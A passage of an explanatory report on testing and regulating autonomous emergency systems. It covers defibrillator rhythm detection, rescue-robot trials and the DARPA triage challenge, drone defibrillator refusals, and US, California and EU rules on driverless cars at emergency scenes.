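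Children are a harder test for these devices. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children's cardiac arrests outside hospital, the device wrongly advised a shock for 3 of 1,515 rhythms and missed 9 of the 85 that physicians had labelled as shockable. It detected 71 of 73 cases of ordinary ventricular fibrillation but only 2 of 6 cases of rapid tachycardia. Six cases are too few for a good estimate, but if they were independent, a device that met the 75% goal would have less than a 4% chance of detecting two or fewer. The combined result for all 85 cases hides this weakness because most of them were ordinary ventricular fibrillation, the rhythm the device handles best.

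### A test that does not depend on the method

The goals cover only the device's decisions, so they apply to a neural network as easily as to written rules. Innolitics' *Avive Automated External Defibrillator (AED) System*, a third-party summary, describes a neural-network device that its maker tested against these goals. After an update, a maker can run the new version on thousands of stored heart rhythms without waiting for new patients. The maker needs to keep some recordings from the developers, because developers who repeatedly test against the same set will gradually fit the software to it.

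Lim and colleagues used such recordings to test a network that removes the effect of chest compressions. The network exceeded the goals for every rhythm, with a sensitivity of 97.5% for ventricular fibrillation. The test had more than 18,000 samples, but the team made them by adding 40 recordings of compressions to the heart rhythms of 464 people, at a single noise level. The result for rapid tachycardia comes from 31 people. The network is promising but has not yet been shown to work during a real resuscitation.

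### Why a collapsed building has no such standard

Several properties of heart rhythms make the defibrillator standard possible. The input is a few seconds of one electrical signal, which engineers can store and replay exactly. Cardiologists have a short list of rhythms, and the association recommended that three experts agree on each test case. The only decisions are to shock or not to shock, and doctors know roughly what harm each error does. Cases are plentiful, with more than 356,000 cardiac arrests outside hospital each year in the United States. Fibrillation is also much the same from one place to another.

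None of this holds for a robot in a collapsed building. There is no agreed list of the ways a building can collapse, and a list based on concrete flats might be of little use for a timber school. The robot's movements change what it sees next and may shift the rubble, so a recording from one robot can't show what would have happened if another had taken a different route. Experts may disagree about whether the robot should have gone in. No one could meet a standard that required tests in 299 collapsed buildings, and 299 runs through one artificial rubble pile would mostly test whether the robot can cross that pile.

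The buyer can still set targets for parts of the job that resemble the heart-rhythm problem. Experts can label stored thermal images in advance as containing a person or not. It is also easy to test hundreds of times whether the robot stops when it loses radio contact, as long as the tests vary the slope, the load and when contact is lost. For the mission as a whole, the buyer has to rely on exercises with rescue teams and on a safety case that states how few collapses the evidence covers.

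## Testing with responders and in the field

A buyer evaluating a rescue robot should start with repeatable laboratory tests, then add surprises that the developers have not seen. Joint exercises with responders should come only after these tests, because they are expensive and, when something goes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the robot, the operator or the plan caused it. The next stage is *shadow operation*, in which the system processes real emergencies without influencing them, followed by limited live use.

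### Repeatable laboratory tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads an international group that has produced more than 50 test methods for ground robots, small drones and aquatic robots. Each method tests one requirement separately, such as crossing a gap, climbing stairs or keeping radio contact. In ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility* (2020), a remotely operated robot crosses a field of ramps that tilt it in different directions. The ramps simulate modest outdoor terrain and indoor debris.

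NIST points out that buyers can directly compare results from different places because every site uses the same method. A team can also repeat a test after each software update. About 30 crossings without a failure would support a claim that the robot fails less than 1 time in 10 on that terrain.

Testing each requirement separately can also miss failures that occur when difficulties combine. A robot might pass the stair test and the radio test but fall when it loses radio contact halfway up a staircase. The ramp test measures the operator's skill as well as the robot's ability, so a buyer should ask who drove the robot and have the service's own staff repeat the test.

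### Breakdowns in the field

A good result on the ramps does not show how long a robot will keep working on a real site. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) examined failures of 15 models of ground robot across 10 studies, including one of the rescue work at the World Trade Center. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) put the average time between failures at 6 to 20 hours for robots in search-and-rescue and military settings. One group of 13 robots averaged 8 hours between failures over two years and was ready for use less than half the time.

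If failures come at a constant rate, the chance of at least one during a mission of *T* hours is:

1 − e^(−T/M)

A robot that fails every 6 hours on average has a 28% chance of breaking down during a two-hour mission, and one that fails every 20 hours has about a 10% chance. If a team sends in four such robots, the chance that at least one breaks down is 33–74%. The mission plan therefore has to cover a robot breaking down in a passage that rescuers need.

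Those robots are more than 20 years old, and today's are much more capable, but recent evidence from real operations is mostly anecdotal. After a parking garage collapsed in Manhattan in April 2023, the city sent in drones and a robot dog, which fell onto its side on the rubble. According to Discover's *Deep Underground, Robotic Teamwork Saves The Day*, the mayor still called the robots a success because they had confirmed that nobody was left inside and kept rescuers out of danger.

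The record from the war in Ukraine is worse. A deputy battalion commander told The Kyiv Independent that robots sent to evacuate wounded soldiers failed to reach them in four out of five cases, according to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted. This is one officer's estimate, and an enemy is trying to destroy the robots and jam their signals, so it is a poor guide to how robots would perform in a collapsed building. Still, it suggests that buyers should ask how many missions reached the casualty, as well as how many hours the robot ran.

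### Surprises on unseen courses

In the next stage, someone outside the development team adds a problem that the developers do not know about. This can show whether the system detects the problem and responds sensibly, but not how often such problems occur in real emergencies, because that person chose the problem.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run the largest tests of this kind. Its Subterranean Challenge, which held its final in 2021, sent teams of robots underground. Discover reports that mud, rubble, narrow passages and large open spaces call for different ways of moving, and that rock blocks radio signals, so robots tend to lose contact with their operator as they go deeper. Teams therefore combined legged, wheeled and flying robots and had them make more decisions themselves.

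Chung, who ran the DARPA SubT Challenge, distinguishes reliability from resilience (*DARPA SubT Challenge*, Inside Unmanned Systems). Reliable equipment works as expected in the conditions people planned for, while resilient equipment still does what they hoped when conditions are unexpected. Laboratory tests mainly measure reliability, so the challenge includes surprises to measure resilience.

DARPA then held the Triage Challenge, in which drones and ground robots find casualties and assess their injuries from a distance. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists the scores from the first two events:

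| Team | Three runs in 2024 | Plane crash, 2025 | Night ambush, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 79, 61, 106 | 536 | 192 |
| RoboScout | 71, 37, 75 | 383 | 247 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 77, 52, 91 | 267 | 279 |
| PRONTO | 0, 56, 0 | 321 | 162 |
| UAS-DTU | 13, 54, 27 | 109 | 278 |
| Chiron | 71, 53, 28 | 176 | 181 |
| AIR TAGS | 29, 0, 0 | 33 | 110 |
| Robotika | Did not compete | 36 | 0 |
| Engineering Dynamics | 0, 62, 0 | Did not compete | Did not compete |
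| POINTER | 0, 19, 0 | Did not compete | Did not compete |
| RAPID | 0, 0, 18 | Did not compete | Did not compete |
| TTT | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 2024, 13 of the 33 runs scored zero. Six of the eleven teams had at least two zeros each, and the other five had none. Nearly every team's final score matches the average of its two best runs, which leaves out the worst. A fire service considering buying one of these systems should also look at the worst run.

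Only 3 of the 18 runs in 2025 scored zero, although the courses were harder. DARPA changed the scoring between the two years, so the two years' scores are not comparable. Success on one course was weak evidence of success on the other. DART won the plane crash course by a wide margin but came fourth on the night course. UAS-DTU came sixth on the plane crash course and finished one point behind the winner on the night course.

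DARPA's *Systems Competition* lists smoke, darkness, casualties under a shallow layer of rubble and injured people walking around among the surprises in the 2025 courses. The courses did not include fire, extreme temperatures, tremors or hazardous materials, so a high score does not show that a robot can work near a burning aircraft.

The best surprises often test an assumption in the design. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing et al., 2025) describes a drone that treats two detections less than 2 metres apart as the same person. This stops the drone from counting a casualty again on each pass, but it could also make the drone count two people lying side by side as one. DARPA's 2025 courses placed some casualties in groups with overlapping limbs, the arrangement most likely to expose that error.

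### Guessing when a sensor fails

A system can also hide a failure by producing an answer anyway. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, describe Team Chiron's fourth-place performance in 2024. A hardware failure before the third mission left too little data to analyse. In the other two missions, sensors often dropped out briefly, and the robot reported only 55 of the 180 findings it should have made about 20 casualties, of which 25 findings were correct.

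The team then added a *Bayesian network*, a model that estimates unknown facts from related known ones. Three emergency-care experts supplied its rules, so it needed no training data. For example, if a camera detects an amputated leg, the network raises the probability of severe bleeding. With the network, the system reported 171 findings, and 96 were correct. This raised the share it got right, out of all 180 findings, from 14% to 53%.

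This is a large improvement, and the method suits a task with so little data, but wrong findings also rose from 30 to 75. The system was right about severe bleeding for 12 of the 19 casualties it assessed, a result that coin flips would match or beat about 18% of the time. A medic needs to know which findings came from a sensor and which from the network, so the screen should mark them differently.

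DARPA's scoring encouraged guesses. In 2024 a wrong answer cost nothing. In 2025 a correct answer about severe bleeding earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 2, so reporting an answer that is right with probability *p* pays off when:

4p − 2(1 − p) > 0

This is true whenever *p* is above one third. There are only two possible answers, so a robot with a covered camera would gain a point on average by choosing at random. To make reporting worthwhile only when *p* is above 80%, the penalty would have to be 16 points. Organisers should base the penalty on the harm a wrong answer would do, and let the system answer "not assessed" without losing points.

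### The wildfire finals

XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions, held the finals of its autonomous wildfire contest near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. Each team had to monitor a large area for eight hours and then find and put out up to three small fires without human help. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) describes three finalists:

- Anduril combined a sensor tower with several kinds of aircraft.
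- AURA Foresight used cameras on raised platforms and ordinary commercial drones.
- Dryad used gas sensors to detect smouldering, then sent one drone to confirm the fire and another to drop water.

The recap of the finals doesn't include detection times, the number of fires extinguished or the winner, so it shows that the teams could bring complete systems to a remote site but not how well the systems worked. Time is so important to Dryad's design, according to XPRIZE, because a drone can put out a fire that has just started but not an established one, so the rest of the system is useless if detection is late.

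Even perfect results would have left a lot of uncertainty. At 95% confidence, a team that put out three fires out of three could still have a true failure rate of up to 63%, and a team with no false alarms in eight hours could still average up to nine a day. A fire service would want weeks of monitoring before it let such a system launch drones by itself.

### Exercises with responders

Joint exercises can reveal problems in how people and machines work together, which tests on a ramp can't measure. A medic may ignore the tablet, misunderstand a symbol or trip over the robot. In May 2026 the US Army had medics in Poland try sensors that use AI to help assess casualties. According to EIN Presswire's *The 68th Theater Medical Command hosts autonomous triage and treatment challenge*, the organisers wanted to know whether the devices gave useful information, whether they got in the way of care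 and whether medics trusted them.

RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, ran its own exercise that summer at a rescue training site in Virginia. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a staged crash of 13 vehicles with about two dozen victims. Two drones and three robot dogs searched for ten minutes. Two medics then went in and used the results to decide whom to treat first.

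The Triage Challenge ended with a similar test in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre in Texas. RoboScout won the $1.5 million first prize, and DART came second. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) reports that one scenario recreated a tornado at an open-air market, with 54 casualties in buildings, basements and cars. RoboScout and its medics found everyone the organisers had placed, while medics working without the technology found about half.

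That comparison is the challenge's most useful result because it measures the team with machines against people working without them. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, says in *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026) that the event "decisively" proved the value of human-machine teams. That seems too strong for a handful of staged scenarios in which the winner did better than unaided medics. Finding a casualty also does not guarantee that someone treats them in time.

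RoboScout's operators also had to control their robots manually for nearly 40% of each run, according to Infobae. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* reports that the scenarios lasted 25 minutes, which works out to almost ten minutes of manual control per run. A real rescue service would need staff for this.

DARPA based half of the main score on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties, and 20% on how many severely injured people the medics treated in time. The rest depended on choosing whom to evacuate. Time that responders lost to a faulty robot would reduce the score only indirectly, and the published measures do not include whether a robot reported its own failures. An exercise meant to test safe failure needs to record both the time lost and whether the robot reported the failure.

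### A scoring sheet for failures

Suppose a robot is searching a training building when the organiser cuts its radio link and blocks the door it came through. Observers could fill in a sheet like this one, with invented results:

| Measure | How to record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise the surprise | From its start until the system logs it, or "never" | 12 seconds |
| Time to a safe state | From its start until the system reaches a state the team defined as safe beforehand | 95 seconds |
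| Responder minutes consumed | Number of people × minutes each spends on the system | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Harm added | Anything worse than in a run without the system | Blocked a stairwell for 4 minutes |
| Told people it had failed | Who received the message, when, and whether they understood it | Operator after 40 seconds; medics never |

The organiser should score these results separately, because in a combined score a quick reaction could make up for a blocked stairwell. The organiser should also compare the time the system takes to reach a safe state with the time to harm in that scenario. For example, a system that takes 95 seconds fails if the roof would have come down after 60.

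To measure added harm, the organiser needs at least one run of the same scenario without the system, preferably with different responders who do not already know where the casualties are. For the last measure, observers should ask responders afterwards what they thought the robot was doing, because a message can arrive on time and still mislead, as Autoland's radio broadcast did in Colorado.

### When developers learn the exercise

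The main objection to exercises is that developers learn to pass the exercise instead of handling emergencies. The Triage Challenge gave them plenty of opportunity to do this. DARPA (2026) says it intended to release draft rules at least nine months before each event, and DARPA's photographs show robots on both 2025 courses at an earlier workshop. RoboScout stages its own mass-casualty scenario before each event, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*. The team's use of manual control in the final stayed just below the 40% limit for a 15-point bonus. This may be a coincidence, but a team that knew the rules would aim for it.

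Much of this preparation is useful because rehearsing helps teams find loose cables and bad batteries. Responders rehearse for the same reason. But a high score may reflect features that only the exercise has. The volunteers in the final wore make-up wounds and warmed artificial blood, so a model could learn to recognise make-up rather than real injuries. Jeremy Pamplin, who managed the challenge, acknowledged that the teams still need to check their models on data from real trauma patients, according to UA.News.

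Testing with hidden scenarios partly addresses the objection. If a robot finds 95% of casualties in rehearsed scenarios and 60% in hidden ones of similar difficulty, the gap is a rough measure of how much the rehearsed result depends on familiarity with the scenarios. Someone outside the company should design the hidden scenarios. Each can serve as a hidden test only once, because the developers then know it. After that it becomes a regression test, which checks that an update has not brought back an old problem.

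But hidden scenarios are limited by what the organisers can imagine and safely stage. If the same people design them every year, developers will start to predict them. Responders from another city could design some scenarios based on incidents they have attended. Keeping a few scenarios back to test the next version of the software would also help.

### Shadow operation

Shadow operation tests a system on real emergencies, which avoids the problem of staging. For example, dispatch software might receive every call and record which ambulance it would have sent, while dispatchers carry on as usual. The service can then count false alarms, find kinds of call that the software handles badly, and measure how often it would have referred a decision to a person.

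The control group in the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial worked much like shadow operation. It showed that dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests the software flagged, soon after the software did. A service could get the same information from a few months of shadow operation before a trial, and then decide whether the possible gain was worth the disruption.

Shadow operation can't show how the situation would have changed if the system had acted. A drone that stays on the ground isn't exposed to the wind above the rooftops, and callers can't react to advice they don't hear. A shadow period may also miss rare events. If a kind of emergency happens once a year on average, a three-month period has only a 22% chance of including one.

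### Live use and refusals

Live use should therefore start small, for example in one district, in daylight, with someone who can stop the system at any time. Drones that carry defibrillators to suspected cardiac arrests, as in Sweden, suit this approach because the ambulance can set off at the same time. If the drone stays on the ground, the patient is no worse off than without it.

A drone will often have to stay on the ground because of wind, ice or restricted airspace. These refusals belong in the results along with the successes. Suppose a service has 200 eligible alerts in its first year, with these invented outcomes:

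| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Refused because of weather | 70 |
| Refused because of airspace | 30 |
| Refused because the drone was not ready | 10 |
| Took off but did not deliver | 10 |
| Delivered after the ambulance arrived | 30 |
| Delivered before the ambulance arrived | 50 |

The operator could truthfully report that 89% of flights delivered a defibrillator. But only 40% of the 200 alerts led to a delivery, and in only 25%, or 50 alerts, did the defibrillator arrive before the ambulance. If those 50 deliveries saved three minutes each, the average saving over all 200 alerts would be 45 seconds. A second operator that flew only in perfect weather might deliver on 39 of 40 flights, a success rate of 98% per flight, yet serve fewer than half as many patients.

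Recording the reason for each refusal shows what to improve. A tougher drone might be able to make some of the 70 flights refused because of weather, but none of the 30 refused because of airspace, which need an agreement with air traffic control. The service should also check whether each refusal was correct. The weather rule is probably too cautious if the wind was within the drone's limit in 20 of the 70 cases, and may be too lax if drones often turn back after take-off.

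A refusal also has to be quick. If it appears on the dispatcher's screen within seconds, the dispatcher can send a bystander to the nearest wall-mounted defibrillator. A three-minute delay may leave the bystander waiting all that time for a drone that isn't coming.

Deliveries need the same scrutiny, because a defibrillator on the lawn helps only if someone fetches it and attaches the pads. The service should record how often that happens, and whether anyone stopped chest compressions to do it. It can then expand to new conditions one at a time, perhaps night flights first and stronger winds later. If it added both at once and the number of deliveries fell, it would not know which change to reverse.

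## Meeting the conditions for permission to operate

A company whose system has done well in exercises and limited live use still needs permission to operate it more widely. Much of what US authorities asked of driverless-car companies in 2026 was advice or a proposal, so an applicant should first find out what is binding.

### The NHTSA letter

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to driverless-car developers on 8 July about "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other responders. It called the problem a functional insufficiency and said emergency scenes are not edge cases. Companies therefore can't answer the complaint by showing that no part was broken or that such scenes are too unusual to plan for.

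The letter has little legal force of its own. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, points out that it is not a binding rule, names no company and sets no performance standard. NHTSA told developers to expect meetings by the end of July to present their solutions, and warned that it would keep using its enforcement powers. NHTSA's follow-up of crash reports contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

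The outcome of the July meetings is unclear. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published on 31 July, describes the agency's public meetings of November 2025 and March 2026 but does not mention the July ones.

NHTSA announced plans for new guidance at the end of that month. The law firm Hunton reports that the guidance will cover dealings with emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, among other topics. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will release draft chapters one at a time for public comment, then combine them into a final document. The last such guidance dates from 2017. Guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it may have to explain why after an accident.

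Binding federal performance requirements will take longer. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it was starting work on them. A three-year research consortium that will gather data for them was announced in July, so its work could last until mid-2029.

### A blocked ambulance in Austin

A mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026 led to an incident of the kind NHTSA described. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that a Waymo car on its way to a passenger stopped across a street near the scene at about 2 a.m. and blocked an ambulance. A police officer spoke to Waymo through the car's speakers and got the company to move the car to a nearby parking garage. The waiting passenger said the delay lasted "a couple of minutes".

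Captain Christa Stedman of the local emergency medical service said the officer had followed established protocol and moved the vehicle quickly. She also said that crews train for driverless cars that stop or don't respond.

Volný, a Czech news site, says that the ambulance had to take another route and that firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars blocking the emergency corridor between 2:10 and 2:30 a.m. It does not name a source for the extra cars, so that claim needs confirmation.

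Even by the emergency service's account, the quick solution depended on an officer having time to deal with a car during a mass shooting. If there really were six cars and each took two minutes, they would have taken 12 minutes of police time.

### California's two deadlines

California has detailed rules that bind companies. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted them on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

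Press accounts often mention a 30-second deadline for companies to respond to first responders' calls and a two-minute deadline to clear a closed area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) confirms the 30-second deadline.

Local emergency officials can now send companies an *emergency geofencing message*, an electronic notice that closes an area to driverless cars. Under the state law, as published by FindLaw, the company must then "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes. The two-minute deadline applies only to sending that direction, and there is no separate deadline for the cars to leave.

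The DMV chose this wording to match the law after commenters objected that an earlier draft went beyond it, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The edits in California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026) show that the draft defined a closed area as one where driverless cars could not operate until officials reopened it. Yet the April announcement still tells the public that cars inside the area must leave and no others may enter, and that violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension. A company would therefore be unwise to treat sending the order as enough.

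A car at 40 km/h covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could start well outside a closed area and enter it before its company has to redirect it. An order also won't move a car that is stuck, like the one that blocked Grant Avenue during the San Francisco blackout.

Cities also need to prepare. Once officials tell a company that they want to send these messages, the company has 30 business days to give them the necessary information. A city that makes this request only when a storm is forecast could wait about six weeks for the information.

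### Applying for a permit in California

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out what a company must provide before it can offer a driverless service. These are the main requirements that affect emergencies, with a few details from the department's announcement:

| Subject | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| Design domain | A description of the domain, and certification that the design stops cars from driving themselves outside it |
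| Difficult conditions | A list of conditions the cars cannot handle reliably, such as fog, black ice or construction zones, and how the cars react to them |
| Safety case | Evidence on functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety |
| Testing | For ordinary cars, 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without one |
| Lost contact | A backup communications network, and a description of what happens if the link fails or weakens |
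| Stopping after a failure | A description of how the car stops safely, away from traffic lanes where practicable |
| Past stops | A report on cars that became immobilised in the previous 12 months |
| Responders | An interaction plan, updated every year, with training and access to manual controls |

The safety case is the most useful of these for novel situations. "Safety of the intended function" covers functional insufficiencies, so an applicant has to address the weakness NHTSA complained about. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the case.

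The list of difficult conditions is weaker, because a company can list only the conditions it knows about. The DMV's examples, which are not exhaustive, do not include emergency scenes. A careful applicant would add police cordons, floodwater and dead traffic lights unprompted.

The rules also require a data recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. In the 2023 Cruise crash, that minimum would have covered the approach but not the dragging afterwards. A buyer or city should ask for a recorder that keeps running until someone has attended to the car.

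When a driverless car commits a moving violation, police can now issue its manufacturer a *notice of noncompliance*, which is not a fine. Volný reports that the company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if someone could have been hurt. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies driverless-car safety, doubts that a fine of several hundred dollars would matter much to a large company. He sees some merit in the argument that keeping a record may be enough, but says the point is what happens next.

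The DMV's other powers could matter more to a company. The agency can now limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it operates. After a series of flood incidents, for example, it could keep cars off low-lying streets in heavy rain without ending the whole service.

### The federal bill

Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would extend similar duties to the whole country. Fischer describes its main provisions:

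- Companies would give every responder agency in their area a standard emergency guide and rescue sheet, and update them within five days of an important change.
- They would have to run a 24-hour hotline that answers within 30 seconds, starting 90 days after the bill becomes law.
- Officials could close an area to driverless cars for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply.
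- NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars must support responders' work.

Companies that broke these rules would face civil penalties, which the July letter does not impose. But the bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it. Even if Congress had passed it in July 2026, the performance standards might not have been ready until July 2028, after Waymo's target date for having 20,000 cars. Until the standards were ready, the bill would mainly regulate communication with responders.

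### San Francisco's proposed conditions

San Francisco wants permits to depend on preparation for large emergencies. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency asked the state's utilities commission to work with the DMV to require the emergency plans the city proposed after the blackout. The requirements would scale with a company's fleet and service area, and could include on-road exercises if an agency requested them.

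During the blackout, up to 64 stopped Waymo cars needed someone to fetch them. If a field crew can fetch two cars an hour, seven crews could fetch all 64 in five hours. A fleet ten times as large, with the same share of cars stuck, would need 64 crews to finish in the same time. A plan that promises only "field support" could mean either number, so the permit should require the plan to state how many crews there are and how soon they can arrive.

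The city also wants to recover some of its costs. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that Supervisor Connie Chan was preparing a fee for cars that impede responders or cause false emergency reports. The fire department told the station it had 31 internal documents on such incidents. They show a recurring problem, but its frequency and harm can't be judged without the number of emergency trips and the length of each delay. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the companies "need to do better" but that he had seen improvements over the last couple of years.

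### Emergency software in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act (2024), an AI system is high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, or to triage emergency patients. The cardiac-arrest alert tested in Copenhagen seems to count as evaluating and classifying calls. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so the Act's detailed duties do not apply directly to robotaxis.

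The duties for these emergency uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has deferred them to 2 December 2027. Three of them are especially relevant when data are scarce:

| Duty | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible, with gaps identified | How many cases of a rare emergency are enough |
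| Robustness | As much resilience as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, for example through backups | What failure rate is acceptable |
| Human oversight | People who understand the system's limits and can override or stop it | How much time they need to do so |

The Act's data requirements resemble an audit of training data. Suppliers must take account of the place and setting where the system will be used, so a supplier of dispatch software for a coastal city would have to consider whether its data cover local floods. Suppliers must also test against measures and probability thresholds that they define beforehand. Because they set the thresholds themselves, a buyer should ask what the thresholds are and why they were chosen.

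The Act's human oversight rules require that staff can remain aware of automation bias. But some Copenhagen dispatchers ignored correct alerts, and training staff only to be sceptical could make this more common. Training should therefore also cover when the software has usually been right.

Most companies that break these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But for emergency uses, the supplier normally assesses its own compliance, without approval from an outside body. An emergency service buying software before December 2027 can write the duties into its contract and arrange its own independent check.

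### What the rules measure

Most of the American rules and proposals measure things that are easy to record. A company can meet each requirement and still leave responders without the information they need:

| Requirement | What the company can show | What responders still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within 30 seconds | A call log | When the road will be clear |
| Direct the fleet within two minutes | The time of the order | Whether every car left |
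| Complete the test miles | A mileage record | How the car behaves at a fire |
| Write a responder plan | A document | Whether the plan works when 100 cars stop |

If a car meets an active emergency scene once in 100,000 miles, as in the earlier invented example, the test miles from both phases together would include one scene on average, with a 37% chance of none. A company would need about 30 million miles to meet the 299 scenes that could support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and even those would cover only the kinds of emergency that happened during the test.

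Federal crash reports do not fill this gap. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June 2025 and the end of the year, but blocking an ambulance without hitting anything does not count as a crash. California's new reports on immobilised cars are more useful here, but they also describe only past events.

Testing how vehicles behave in unseen events may be difficult under future federal standards. By law, the standards must use objective terms and let manufacturers make sure that their vehicles comply, so it is hard to keep a test scenario hidden. NHTSA could publish the elements of a test, such as smoke, hoses, parked fire engines and hand signals, then combine them at random. This would test how vehicles handle new combinations of familiar elements, but not hazards that nobody had thought to include.

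A permit could require an independent assessor to run a few hidden scenarios before each large expansion. The assessor would record whether the car detected that something was wrong, how long it blocked the road and how much help it needed. These tests could reveal a dangerous response before it spread to thousands of cars, though they would not prove that the failure rate is low.

### National standards and local plans

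Companies have good reasons to want one set of national rules. Without them, a car operating in 20 cities might have to handle 20 kinds of closure message and 20 reporting systems, and each extra version is another chance for a mistake. Responders would benefit too if every driverless car had the same manual controls and hotline procedure. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, told the DMV that it supported a "clear, safe, and workable pathway" to deployment.

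In July 2026 the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, to avoid a patchwork of rules. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) suggests that federal law may already override California's requirements for a two-way voice device in the car and a light showing that it is driving itself.

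The case for flexible rules is also strong. NHTSA argues that one fixed set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life is often impractical because driving software keeps changing. It has therefore exempted Zoox from some vehicle standards, under operating conditions that it can change later. Flexible conditions could also help cities, provided that NHTSA tightens them after a bad incident as readily as it relaxes them when operations go well.

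Cities reply that a national rule cannot specify where cars should park during a local evacuation. *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), from NACTO, an association of North American cities and transit agencies, asks NHTSA to address responders' inability to move driverless cars quickly from emergency scenes. It also acknowledges that driverless cars can help people who have difficulty using existing transport, such as people with visual disabilities.

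San Francisco wants local planning to be mandatory because, in its experience, companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending. This is a serious argument against relying on voluntary cooperation, since companies may have less incentive to cooperate once they have the permit. But this is one city's experience, and comparable evidence from other cities would strengthen the argument.

San Francisco also wants the number, length and location of stops to be public. Planners could use this information to check, for example, whether a depot is too close to a fire station. Companies treat some of the data as confidential, and the city warns that ride-hailing companies have fought similar disclosure for more than a decade. It has asked the utilities commission to decide in advance which data should normally be public. A company may have a fair claim to keep passenger journeys or commercial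 plans private, but that claim does not extend to how long an empty car blocked a public road.

The two sides' demands are partly compatible. National rules could cover closure messages, manual controls and minimum performance, and local plans could cover evacuation routes, parking places and exercises. But if Congress overrides state rules before NHTSA finishes its own standards, cities could have only guidance in place of binding protections, possibly for several years. Congress could avoid this by keeping state emergency rules in force until equivalent federal ones take effect.
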